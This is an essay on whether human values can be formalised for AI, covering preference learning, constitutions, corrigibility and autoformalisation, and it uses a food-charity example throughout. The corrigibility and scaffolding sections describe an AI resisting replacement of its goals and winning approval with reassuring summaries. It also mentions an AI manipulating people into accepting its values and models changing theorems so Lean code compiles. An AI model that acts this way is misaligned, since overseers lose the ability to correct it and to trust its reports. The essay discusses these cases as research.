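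Supporters of assistance games can reply that their AI meets the condition by design. In the off-switch game, the plan's value to the human is fixed before the AI moves, so the AI gains nothing by refusing to learn what that value is. This reply works in the model, but outside it people's preferences change, partly in response to the AI, and designers have to decide which changes count as learning and which as manipulation.

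Armstrong didn't know how to design an agent that satisfies the full condition, so he suggested a simpler alternative. When programmers replace the AI's goal, the AI receives a constant bonus or penalty that exactly cancels what it would expect to gain or lose from the change. It then has no reason to resist or seek the new goal. But it also has no reason to look for better values, and it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

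### The specification trap

Assistance games also assume that there is a criterion to learn. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that these games can represent doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. Spizzirri objects more broadly to any attempt to align a highly capable, autonomous AI by fixing its values in a formal object, such as a reward model or a constitution. The argument combines three older philosophical problems.

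David Hume observed that facts alone never establish what anyone ought to do. Someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep conviction, following the crowd, misunderstanding the question or trying to influence the AI, and the record of their choice looks the same in each case. At 412 Food Rescue, for example, food was split unevenly out of convenience, so an AI that inferred a value from the split would be wrong.

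Hume's point means that no one can derive a criterion from behaviour without further assumptions. The charity can still read a proposed rule and decide to adopt it, and the rule's authority then comes from that decision. Hume's point also applies to every alternative, and Spizzirri accepts that nothing can close the gap between is and ought.

The argument from *value pluralism* comes from Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If he was right, there is no correct weight for the charity to discover when it trades poverty against driving time. Spizzirri argues that keeping a separate score for each value only postpones the problem, because the AI eventually has to choose a plan and the choice implies a weighting. Telling an AI to be helpful and harmless likewise doesn't settle what it should do when the two conflict.

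This is a serious argument against a complete ranking of all outcomes, but a much weaker one against partial rules. A ban on sending chicken to a site without a refrigerator doesn't require a common measure of values. A specification can also list the conflicts that the AI must leave to people, who will have to make choices that no formula justifies, as they already do.

The remaining problem is that AI changes the world for which people wrote its values. Suppose developers train a model to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later models learn to give clear explanations that don't reflect how they reached their answers. "Transparent" could now mean explaining clearly or explaining accurately, and the old training doesn't distinguish the two. The meaning of "consent" could split in the same way if users approve an assistant's actions only because it has built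 an emotional bond with them. Spizzirri argues that new data can't fix this, because people express that data in the old concepts.

That argument counts against a fixed specification, as Spizzirri says explicitly. The trap arises when a specification stops changing in response to the process it governs. Fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, so the charity could probably keep its formula and review it every few months.

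Spizzirri doesn't think regular reviews are enough for autonomous AI, because they replace "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". Spizzirri proposes an AI that revises its goals and moral concepts while it operates, through constant contact with people and the consequences of its actions. Several AIs and people would probably have to interact, since Spizzirri suspects that values don't form in isolation.

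This is the least convincing part of the paper. Nobody has built such an AI, and the tests that would distinguish real moral development from a good imitation are left to later papers. Spizzirri admits that the AI's values might drift away from ours, but considers this manageable because adults can observe children's moral development and intervene when it goes wrong. Adults know far more than small children, though, and people may not have that advantage over the AI systems that worry Spizzirri most.

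### Norms that suit an AI's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) take a more practical approach to value pluralism in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that ranking outcomes discards those reasons. It also forces comparisons that people may be unable to make. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at risk of severe poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They might find neither option better without finding them equally good. If the options were equally good, a small pay rise in one country would settle the choice, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

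Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still recommend formal tools, but ones that can express more, such as separate scores for separate values and logics that can describe keeping a promise over time. They also accept ordinary reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality or comfort. A single score might therefore be fine for dividing surplus bread between similar shelters, but not for deciding the charity's purpose.

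They would have a general-purpose assistant follow norms suited to its role instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants. It helps them think through a hard choice without pretending that one option is best, and lets their values change without manipulating them. It may also refuse to harm other people. A system that allocates food would need different norms.

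In their view, developers already do something like this. People who rate a model's answers usually judge them by a standard for assistants, whether they are helpful or harmless, rather than report what they personally want. Their ratings are evidence about that standard, so the aim is to get the standard right, even where most raters miss something.

The people affected should agree on the norms for each kind of system. This avoids having to combine everyone's preferences about everything, so it also avoids some of the impossibility results for voting. But agreement can still require more than majority support. For example, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy it.

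Dividing the criterion by role or context also creates a technical problem. Suppose an assistant has a different reward function for each kind of instruction and tries to maximise the total. It can then increase its total reward by persuading its user to give easier instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an AI that has preferences within each context but none between contexts, so it has no reason to steer the user from one to another. They say it is unclear how to build such an AI at scale.

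Their proposal leaves much of the two-stage plan intact. An AI could still help people formalise what a good assistant or a fair food allocator does, which is a much smaller job than formalising everything people value. However, people who disagree about values will also disagree about roles. For example, a good assistant could be one that respects its user's autonomy or one that protects its user from bad decisions.

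### Thick models of value

The most constructive of these critics want a formalisation that captures more than a utility function or a constitution does. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, accept the complaints about preferences but also object to leaving values as plain text. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas. A capable model will usually choose sensibly, as supporters of the third view would point out. But the text doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so developers can't check that the model will be consistent. If they add "but be safe" after an accident, the model may start refusing all medical questions.

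They propose *thick models of value*, which record why a value matters, how it relates to other values and where it applies. They compare such a model to a grammar, which restricts the form of a sentence but leaves the speaker free to say anything. For instance, a model might accept only values that are part of living well, and exclude slogans, addictions and things people want only as a means, such as wealth.

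Their main example is the *moral graph*. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would focus on. Someone whose first answer is "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might, on reflection, care about whether the girl can talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. An algorithm uses these judgements to find the values that the group considers wisest.

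Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is encouraging for such a divisive subject, but it doesn't show that an AI can apply the values well, since the method doesn't cover turning them into answers for the girl.

The "full stack" in the title refers to the institutions around an AI. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score for the recommendation system, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market. Aligning the recommendation system with the company's goals would not bring back what the user wanted. One proposed remedy is an AI intermediary that negotiates for thousands of customers and pays suppliers according to how much they improve those customers' lives, as the customers judge it. Edelman and colleagues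 acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

If they work, they would give the two-stage plan a better language for its specifications, so this is an argument against crude formalisation, not against formalisation in general. It is hard to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues say that their approach doesn't impose any particular vision of a good life, but a filter on the form of values can still affect whose values get through. It might classify the charity treasurer's concern about the cost of each meal as only a means to an end, while easily accepting a volunteer's talk of compassion.

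## Whether a criterion can be recovered from what people say and do

The two-stage plan begins with evidence about what people value. Even with enough evidence to predict every decision the food charity's dispatcher would ever make, an AI might not be able to tell what the dispatcher wants. People make mistakes, and the AI would have to distinguish the dispatcher's mistakes from the decisions that reflect the dispatcher's aims.

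Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person with a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and habits. If π is what the person would do in every situation, the AI knows π and has to find a pair that satisfies:

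*p*(*R*) = π

Every reward function *R* is compatible with the policy π under some planner, because one can always choose a planner that produces π whatever *R* is.

### A dispatcher with two options

Suppose a dispatcher can send cooked chicken either to the pantry, which has a refrigerator, or to the shelter, which doesn't. On quiet days the dispatcher chooses the pantry, and on busy days the shelter. At least five explanations predict exactly this behaviour.

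| Explanation | Where the dispatcher wants the chicken | How the dispatcher chooses | What an AI with the same goal would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes when rushed | The pantry | Best option on quiet days, worst on busy days | Choose the pantry every day |
| The reverse | The shelter | Worst option on quiet days, best on busy days | Choose the shelter every day |
| Always right | The pantry on quiet days, the shelter on busy days | Always the best option | Copy the dispatcher |
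| Always wrong | The shelter on quiet days, the pantry on busy days | Always the worst option | Do the opposite of the dispatcher |
| Pure habit | Anywhere | By a fixed routine | Have no reason to choose either |

The behaviour fits the top and second rows equally well. Most people would instinctively pick the top row, but an AI that believed the second would spoil the chicken every day. Watching the dispatcher for another year wouldn't help, since each explanation can account for whatever happens next. This is a failure of identifiability, which means that even unlimited evidence of this kind would not single out one criterion.

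### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward function. Turning the table's first row into its second takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward function, so the two programs are almost the same length.

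The explanations in the last three rows are a bigger problem because they are among the simplest. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these contain almost nothing else. A sensible explanation must also specify how the person goes wrong, which can be complicated. In one experiment cited in the paper, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of what these people wanted would have to include details like that.

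The claim that sensible explanations are more complicated is a conjecture, and the results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language. But the problem with the minus signs is enough to show that simplicity can't be used to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Inferring the wrong goal could also lead to a large loss. Behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function, and whatever an AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest loss possible.

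### Assumptions that restore an answer

People constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that designers must build some into any AI that learns preferences.

The usual assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they make random mistakes but choose better options more often. For two options, a common version is:

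P(pantry) ÷ P(shelter) = e^(*R*(pantry) − *R*(shelter))

If the dispatcher chooses the pantry 90% of the time, the pantry's reward is higher by ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2. This rules out the reverse explanation. But suppose the charity is so busy that the dispatcher rushes most deliveries and chooses the pantry only 30% of the time. The formula now gives ln(0.3 ÷ 0.7), or about −0.85, so the AI concludes that the dispatcher prefers the shelter, and more data of the same kind would make it more confident.

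Researchers can instead model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with the preferences. This works if they have thought of the right biases. They could also ask the dispatcher, but answering a question is also behaviour, and people can lie or misjudge themselves. Trusting answers given under suitable conditions is another normative assumption, though usually a sensible one.

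The theorem therefore shows only that an AI needs more than data to learn what people want, not that it can't learn it. It's easy to rule out that a dispatcher secretly wants the chicken to spoil, but harder to judge cases where a mistake looks like a preference. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that 16% of users give no weight to accuracy, as judged for the study, when choosing between chatbot answers. These users may not care about accuracy, or they may be unable to tell which answer is accurate. To serve them well, an AI should behave very differently in the two cases.

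### Armstrong's plan for constructing a utility function

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for turning one person's preferences into a utility function. The AI would do most of the inferring, but people would have to supply the right assumptions and method (Future of Life Institute, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, 2019).

Armstrong's main assumption is that preferences exist in people's mental models. When someone thinks "I wish I was rich", they compare two situations that differ in only one respect. Armstrong calls this a *partial preference*. It is part of how the person thinks, not just how they behave, so the theorem doesn't rule out finding it. (Ku's MetaEthical.AI looks inside the head for a similar reason.) Armstrong accepts that the facts don't force anyone to treat these thoughts as the person's preferences.

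The utility function is then built up roughly as follows.

1. Find the person's partial preferences and how strong they are, including those they would reveal if asked a short hypothetical question. Longer or stranger questions might create preferences that weren't there before.
2. Group similar preferences and extend them to situations the person has never considered.
3. Put them on a common scale and add them up, giving less weight to preferences about extreme situations.
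4. Adjust the weights using *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as "I want to be more generous".

For example, suppose a dispatcher gives weight 3 to feeding the neediest people and weight 4 to avoiding long drives. Compared with a nearby site in a richer area, a distant site in a poor area scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the nearby site gets the food. But the dispatcher may also think that convenience shouldn't decide who eats. If this meta-preference halves the weight on driving, the distant site scores 3 − 2 = 1 and gets the food.

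The method also corrects for false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly think it would make them happy and respected, the AI should promote their happiness and respect and discourage the relationship.

The step that extends preferences to new situations is probably the weakest. One critic asked how machine learning could extend a preference for positive conscious experiences to every possible physical system, when nobody knows which systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that standard methods couldn't do this yet. Nobody can read partial preferences from a brain, so a practical version would have to rely on what people say and do, and on assumptions about when to believe it. Armstrong argues that even a rough approximation would avoid disasters that everyone can recognise, such as an AI that ends all human contact because relationships can be painful.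 A follow-up, *Full toy model for preference learning*, applies the procedure to an invented agent with contradictory preferences, partly to find out where it works badly.

### Language models can supply some of the assumptions

Language models learn from a lot of human writing about why people do things, so they may have picked up many of the shared assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong say are missing from behaviour.

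Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student likes small classes, not that they prefer names near the start of the alphabet. A standard preference model doesn't include this common sense, so it treats both explanations as equally plausible. The researchers therefore had a language model list reasons for choosing various options and condense them into ten dimensions, which for ethical dilemmas included privacy and moral integrity. They then described each person's preferences using only those dimensions.

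They tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films, each making just 20 choices. Among the third of participants who gave no other feedback, the ten dimensions predicted held-out choices better than ten random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random dimensions are a weak baseline, though. A standard statistical method that picks out the main ways the options differ, without considering anyone's reasons, did about as well as the ten dimensions for films but less well for dilemmas. The model's knowledge of human reasons therefore seems to have helped more with moral choices, which is encouraging for the two-stage plan.

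Other participants could see and correct what the model had inferred about them after each choice. Letting people confirm or delete these inferences improved accuracy by another 4.5 points for dilemmas but didn't improve it for films. Letting them adjust the strength of each inference added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. However, people who had confirmed or deleted inferences about films clearly preferred the resulting description of their tastes, even though it predicted their choices no better. So if someone says that a specification describes them well, this is only weak evidence that it is right.

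An AI can also interview people. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. It then estimated how likely they were to answer yes in new cases. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences instead or, for articles, labelled examples. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of topic and method.

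Interviews with yes-or-no questions gave better predictions than written descriptions on all three topics, although the study was too small to establish the difference for the topic of stealing bread. When all styles of interview were included, interviews beat written descriptions in only six of ten comparisons. Participants generally found being interviewed no more demanding than writing.

For email addresses, predictions were slightly less accurate with the written descriptions than with no information about the person. This may be noise, but some people did break their own rules. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". This person probably hadn't thought of universities when writing the rule, so it would be a mistake to treat the rule as their real criterion and the later judgement as an error.

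### Compressing choices into written principles

Constitutional AI starts with written principles and uses them to judge answers. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) instead derive the principles from people's choices between answers. They show a language model pairs of answers, marked with the one people preferred, and ask it to suggest principles that would explain each choice. They then merge similar suggestions and keep those that best help to predict the choices. The result is a short constitution that people can read and edit, which makes it one of the closest existing examples of the plan's first stage.

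*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far, using three sets of human preferences and six language models. A model following the recovered principles reproduced 64.5% of choices it hadn't seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Improving the principles raised this only to 65.5%.

The principles also left a lot undecided. Clifford and colleagues compared a model that read the whole constitution with a simple procedure that counted each principle as one vote. Using the same principles, the two agreed on 73% of choices, or 78% after the improvements. When two different models applied the same principle, they favoured the same answer about 73% of the time, while a single model gave the same answer on repeated runs 81% of the time. A constitution of this kind is therefore incomplete until someone specifies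 which model will read it and how to handle conflicts. This counts against the idea that ordinary language is precise enough by itself, though a longer document with reasons and examples might do better than a list.

These datasets mix people with different tastes, and no single list of principles could satisfy all of them. Some of the choices that the principles fail to predict are probably due to these differences rather than to mistakes by the method. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* finds that 46% of users dislike emoji and 9% prefer shorter answers.

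The original experiments by Findeis and colleagues are more encouraging because some had a known answer. They made up preferences such as cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream, with ten examples of each, and the method often recovered principles close to the ones they had used. They also reversed the preferences in a real dataset, so that the worse answer counted as better. Given principles recovered from 65 of these examples, GPT-4o correctly predicted 66% of new choices, compared with 27% without them. So the principles contained information about the data that was missing from GPT-4o's default judgments of what people like. But GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so the result again depends on which model uses them.

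Some recovered principles are clearly not criteria anyone would endorse. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) found one that favoured whichever answer engaged with "the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. Better filtering can remove principles like this. Raters' tendency to prefer long answers is harder to deal with. In one large dataset, a principle favouring answers that are "overly lengthy" matched 57% of the choices it applied to. Raters may value detail, or they may mistake length for quality. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions can explain the same data equally well and that a good fit doesn't show why people made their choices. Putting the explanation into words doesn't solve this problem, which also arose in the dispatcher example.

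### People change their criteria while applying them

All these methods assume that a person's criterion stays the same while the AI learns it. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine experienced developers write tests for a language model that extracted the names of people and organisations from tweets. The developers graded the model's answers, and an AI assistant turned their criteria into automatic checks.

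Many of the developers changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. One developer twice failed an answer they thought was acceptable, to be consistent with their earlier grades. An AI that learned from those grades would have learned a standard the developer no longer held.

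The developers needed criteria to grade the answers, but had to start grading to find out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have solved this, because the criteria depended partly on what the model produced. They may be right, but a study of nine people working on an unfamiliar task for up to 40 minutes is too limited to show that criteria never settle.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated research ideas in their own fields in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. They were not told that one idea appeared in both rounds. The two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. But the researchers gave originality, feasibility and other qualities about the same importance in both rounds.

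People seem to me to be applying a fairly stable criterion inconsistently, and "drift" may be too strong a word. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which wasn't statistically significant. Even so, the change matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI system to match the first-round ratings, and it seemed to improve in the second round, but the improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in the repeated idea's rating.

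Machines that write grading criteria also need to revise them. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a system kept adding criteria during training as new weaknesses appeared, including some against unnecessary detail. So at least some revision is needed because nobody can list every way an answer might go wrong before seeing any answers, not because humans are inconsistent.

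### Whether the criterion exists before anyone formalises it

Economists have long disagreed about whether preferences are more than summaries of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some in the 1930s stopped treating utility as a measurable quantity but still held that preferences are real mental evaluations, not stories people tell afterwards about their behaviour. If a preference were only a summary of choices, an AI could recover it by recording them. But then the dispatcher's hurried deliveries to the shelter would be part of the criterion, and nobody could call them mistakes.

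Some criteria seem to exist before anyone writes them down. The charity always wanted its chicken to stay cold, even if no one had mentioned a refrigerator, and everyone would agree as soon as someone pointed out the problem. But a dispatcher might never have had a definite weight in mind for poverty against driving time, and might settle on one only because the AI asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who think people construct their preferences, would expect this.

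Armstrong says that his method constructs a utility function rather than discovering one. The person being modelled can still look at the result and object, so a commenter on the agenda went too far in arguing that once designers have chosen a method and a model of the person, there are no "actual preferences" left for the AI to check its answer against. But Armstrong expects people to object to almost any machine that tells them what they really want. He suggested that an AI with a safe enough utility function might subtly manipulate them into accepting it, which would remove one of the few remaining checks.

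Li and colleagues looked for signs that being interviewed changed people's preferences. People who had talked to GPT-4 gave about the same answers to the test questions, on average, as people who had written descriptions. This is mildly reassuring, but the averages would look the same if the interviews had pushed people in opposite directions. The interviews also lasted only five minutes, much less than it would take to formalise everything that matters to a charity.

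### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test whether an AI can tell mistakes from aims by giving people goals that the AI doesn't know. For example, they could pay participants to allocate food using a particular weight *k*, then cause systematic errors with time pressure or misleading information. The AI would try to work out *k* from the participants' choices and from interviewing them about their reasons, without letting them reveal the number. If it succeeded even with kinds of error that nobody had described to it, Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem would matter much less in practice, because language models would already have good enough assumptions. If it regularly mistook errors for goals, people would have to supply the assumptions themselves.

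People's own values need a different test, because no researcher knows the right answer. Several AI models could interview the same people separately, with different questions in a different order, and each write a specification of their values. The participants would then judge a set of unfamiliar cases twice, a few weeks apart. If the specifications differed on these cases about as often as the participants changed their own judgements, and also predicted those judgements well, there would be good reason to think the interviews had found values the participants already held. If the specifications differed far more often, but participants endorsed whichever one they were shown, then what the AI goes on to optimise would depend partly on which model did the interview.

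## Who checks the formalisation, and what the first AI must already get right

Suppose an AI has interviewed everyone at the food charity and written a specification. Supporters of the second view accept that proving a delivery plan satisfies the specification can't show that the specification matches what the charity meant. The guarantees of *LeanGuard* (2026), a system that checks an AI agent's actions against a formal policy, likewise hold only "relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs".

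Someone has to compare the specification with the intention behind it. People can try to do this themselves with the help of tools, or leave it to the AI. If they leave it to the AI, the plan depends on what that AI already gets right.

### "Work out what we value, then adopt it"

The shortest version of the two-stage plan is a single instruction to the AI: work out what we value, then adopt it. Bensinger argued in 2013 that programmers still have to specify this instruction. "We" could mean the charity's staff, its donors or the people who eat the food. "Value" could mean what they say, what they choose or what they would want after long reflection. "Work out" needs a method and a stopping point. Telling the AI to interpret these words as the programmers intended only adds another instruction that needs interpreting.

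A superintelligent AI would know what its programmers intended, but Bensinger's point was that this knowledge comes too late. The programmers write the goal of a much weaker AI, and that goal guides everything the AI later becomes. By the time it understands what they wanted, it has no reason to care unless its original goal gave it one. The programmers can't ask the superintelligence how to write that goal, because they have to write it before the superintelligence exists.

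A proposal by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 20*, shows how much a simple instruction can leave open. Davis thought that teaching a machine ethics as people now understand it was one of the easier problems in AI. He suggested picking some admirable people who are now dead, so that the AI can't manipulate them, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. A reader pointed out that if the instruction defines these people as the ones described in certain books, the AI could rewrite the books. Another replied that designers could make the AI care about the people themselves and not the books, which may well be possible, but designers would have to specify that too.

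Critics of the regress argument replied that an AI with good English has no special reason to misunderstand "value", and that programmers can test its understanding as it develops. Language models make this reply much stronger because they can discuss the instruction sensibly and ask whom "we" includes. In practice, the regress can stop at an AI that needs no further explanation, but the plan then depends, as in the third view, on that AI's judgement and on whether it acts on what it understands.

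### Starting with a temporary goal

Bostrom described a timing problem in which an AI may be unable to represent human values while it is unintelligent, but may resist changes to its goals once it is superintelligent. One solution he considered is *motivational scaffolding*, in which programmers start the AI with a simple goal that they can write down exactly. The AI learns about the world while pursuing this goal, and when its concepts are good enough, the programmers replace the temporary goal with the one they really want.

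In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom himself pointed out the main weakness of scaffolding. The AI pursues its temporary goals for their own sake, so it "might be expected to resist having them replaced". Suppose the charity's AI starts with the goal of delivering as many meals as possible. It can predict that it will deliver fewer meals if it switches to a goal that also protects the drivers, so it has a reason to prevent the switch. Scaffolding therefore requires a first AI that is clever enough to understand human values but either too weak to stop the replacement or willing to accept it.

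*Superintelligence 20* asks why anyone would switch the AI on before it could understand human values. The suggested answer was that it would have to interact with the world to acquire the right concepts. Language models acquire many of those concepts from text before anyone trains them to act as agents, so this timing problem now looks easier than it did in 2014. However, developers keep retraining models that already act on goals, and those models could still have an incentive to resist.

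### Whether a roughly aligned AI would improve its own target

Christiano is more optimistic. In *Corrigibility*, a 2017 post, he uses the word *corrigible* for an AI that helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Most agents would want to build successors that share their own preferences, including any errors in them, whereas a corrigible AI wants successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Christiano calls this a broad "basin of attraction", because AIs that start with different errors should all move towards the same acceptable outcome. People might then manage with "a good enough formalization".

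He thinks that getting into the basin takes fairly little knowledge. An AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values to predict that someone who presses the off button wants it to turn off, or that people don't want it to lie to them. More capable AIs should predict such things better.

The essay *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* lists what the first AI would need:

- It must be willing to change its goals, and understand that it can't use its current goals to decide whether to do so, because they would always favour staying the same.
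- It must care what people want. The essay accepts that this requires an AI that is already approximately aligned.
- Its revisions must make things better overall, which the essay compares to a large and difficult scientific research project.

### The case against relying on such a ladder

An AI may correct errors in how it pursues its target without correcting errors in the target itself. For example, two AIs might each revise the charity's delivery formula every month. One wants what the trustees would want if they understood all the consequences, and the other wants the trustees to approve the formula. At first they make the same revisions, because fixing obvious mistakes serves both aims. Later, the second AI finds that it can win approval more easily by writing a reassuring summary than by improving the formula. It is still improving by its own standard, and it would regard an attempt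 to change that standard as a mistake.

Some errors also fall outside the basin and can't be corrected. One commenter compared a corrigible AI to a space probe that engineers can reprogram by radio. They can change almost anything about it, but if they accidentally upload software that stops it responding to radio commands, they can't send a correction.

Yudkowsky objected that nobody should rely on corrigibility unless it is simple enough for people to formalise and check themselves. An AI that seemed corrigible while it was less capable than people might later reconsider corrigibility and apply it in extreme ways. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, so the AI wouldn't treat it as a separate principle to re-examine. But he granted that learned corrigibility can't protect against failures of the learning process, and described his argument as "not at all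 formal".

*Bootstrapped Alignment*, another essay, supports the ladder only with reservations. It recommends using an AI that is too weak to cause a catastrophe to build one that is aligned by design, ideally with a mathematical proof. But the first AI could turn out to be stronger than its builders intended, and they probably wouldn't notice. It may also be unusually bad at finding its trainers' mistakes, because if they made the same error throughout the training data, it learned that error as the correct answer.

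None of this shows that the ladder must fail. Anthropic already uses a short one when it has Claude rewrite the conversations that train later models, and Anthropic can test the results. The argument for the ladder is weakest when people can no longer check a step, so it depends heavily on how well AI translates intentions and how well people can check the translation.

### How well AI translates mathematics

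The best measurements of *autoformalisation*, the machine translation of ordinary language into something a computer can check, come from mathematics. Researchers often translate into Lean, a programming language for theorems and proofs. A translated theorem that compiles is a well-formed statement in Lean, but it may be a different theorem from the original.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 could test its translations in Lean and read the error messages. Its translations compiled for 87% of the statements, but two language models acting as judges accepted only 58% of the 227 as faithful. Three people reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong. So for at least 24% of the statements, the agent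 wrote Lean that compiled but had the wrong meaning.

Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 produce many more translations that compiled, but the judges rejected a larger share of them. Without any tools, it produced 54 that compiled, and the judges rejected 9. With the error messages, it produced 203, and the judges rejected 76. GPT-5.2 had sometimes got its code to compile by changing the theorem.

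One faulty translation was of a textbook theorem about sets of matrices. The theorem says that if a set contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each member, it must contain the identity matrix. This assumes that all the matrices have inverses, which the textbook leaves unstated and the translation omits. Lean's library defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation without containing the identity. The three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

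Newer models do far better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94% and 96% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, the judge, accepted 83% for each. A further review by AI models classified only 4 of the 54 rejections as translation errors and attributed most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the true error rates are unknown. Still, the judge now often seems less reliable than the translator.

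This makes the remaining errors expensive to find. Let *e* be the share of translations that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong ones that the judge misses, and *f* the share of correct ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then:

*e*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

Suppose an AI translates 1,000 rules and gets 10 wrong, and both *m* and *f* are 10%. The judge rejects 9 of the wrong translations and 99 of the correct ones, so only about 8% of its rejections are of wrong translations. Someone has to go through all 108 to find the 9, and the judge still accepts one wrong translation.

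People make these mistakes too. *ReForm* (2025) found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written formal statements in miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. Language models aren't reliable checkers either. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), a model judge often dismissed small differences that significantly changed the meaning, and its ratings suggested that extra attempts helped almost twice as much as human experts found.

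An AI can also misrepresent a text by correcting its mistakes. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts reviewed a tool for checking students' proofs and found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, that stopped the step from compiling, and the tool corrected it even though it had been told to preserve what the student meant. This could be a serious problem when an AI formalises values. If a manager's instructions conflict, an AI that has to produce consistent logic may resolve the conflict itself, and the manager may never learn of it.

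### How well AI translates laws and policies

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from its wildlife law. A language model translated each rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver, a program that can search for a case where two formulas differ, checked whether the two logical formulas were equivalent. On the first attempt, 45% to 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. After the models diagnosed and repaired their own errors, 79% to 86% passed.

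A pass is useful evidence that a formalisation is faithful, but not proof. In a rough automatic comparison, about 16% of the rules that passed still seemed to differ from the original. One of the researchers also judged 25 formalisations without knowing which had passed, and found 13 of the 14 passing ones and 8 of the 11 failing ones faithful. The other four had only minor faults. This is encouraging, though the sample is tiny, and it shows that many failures are false alarms.

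The rules that stayed difficult tended to have exceptions, complicated combinations of "and" and "or", thresholds that depend on something else, or concepts missing from the formal vocabulary. In a typical failure, the model turned an exception into a positive statement when translating back, and then formalised the opposite of what the law meant.

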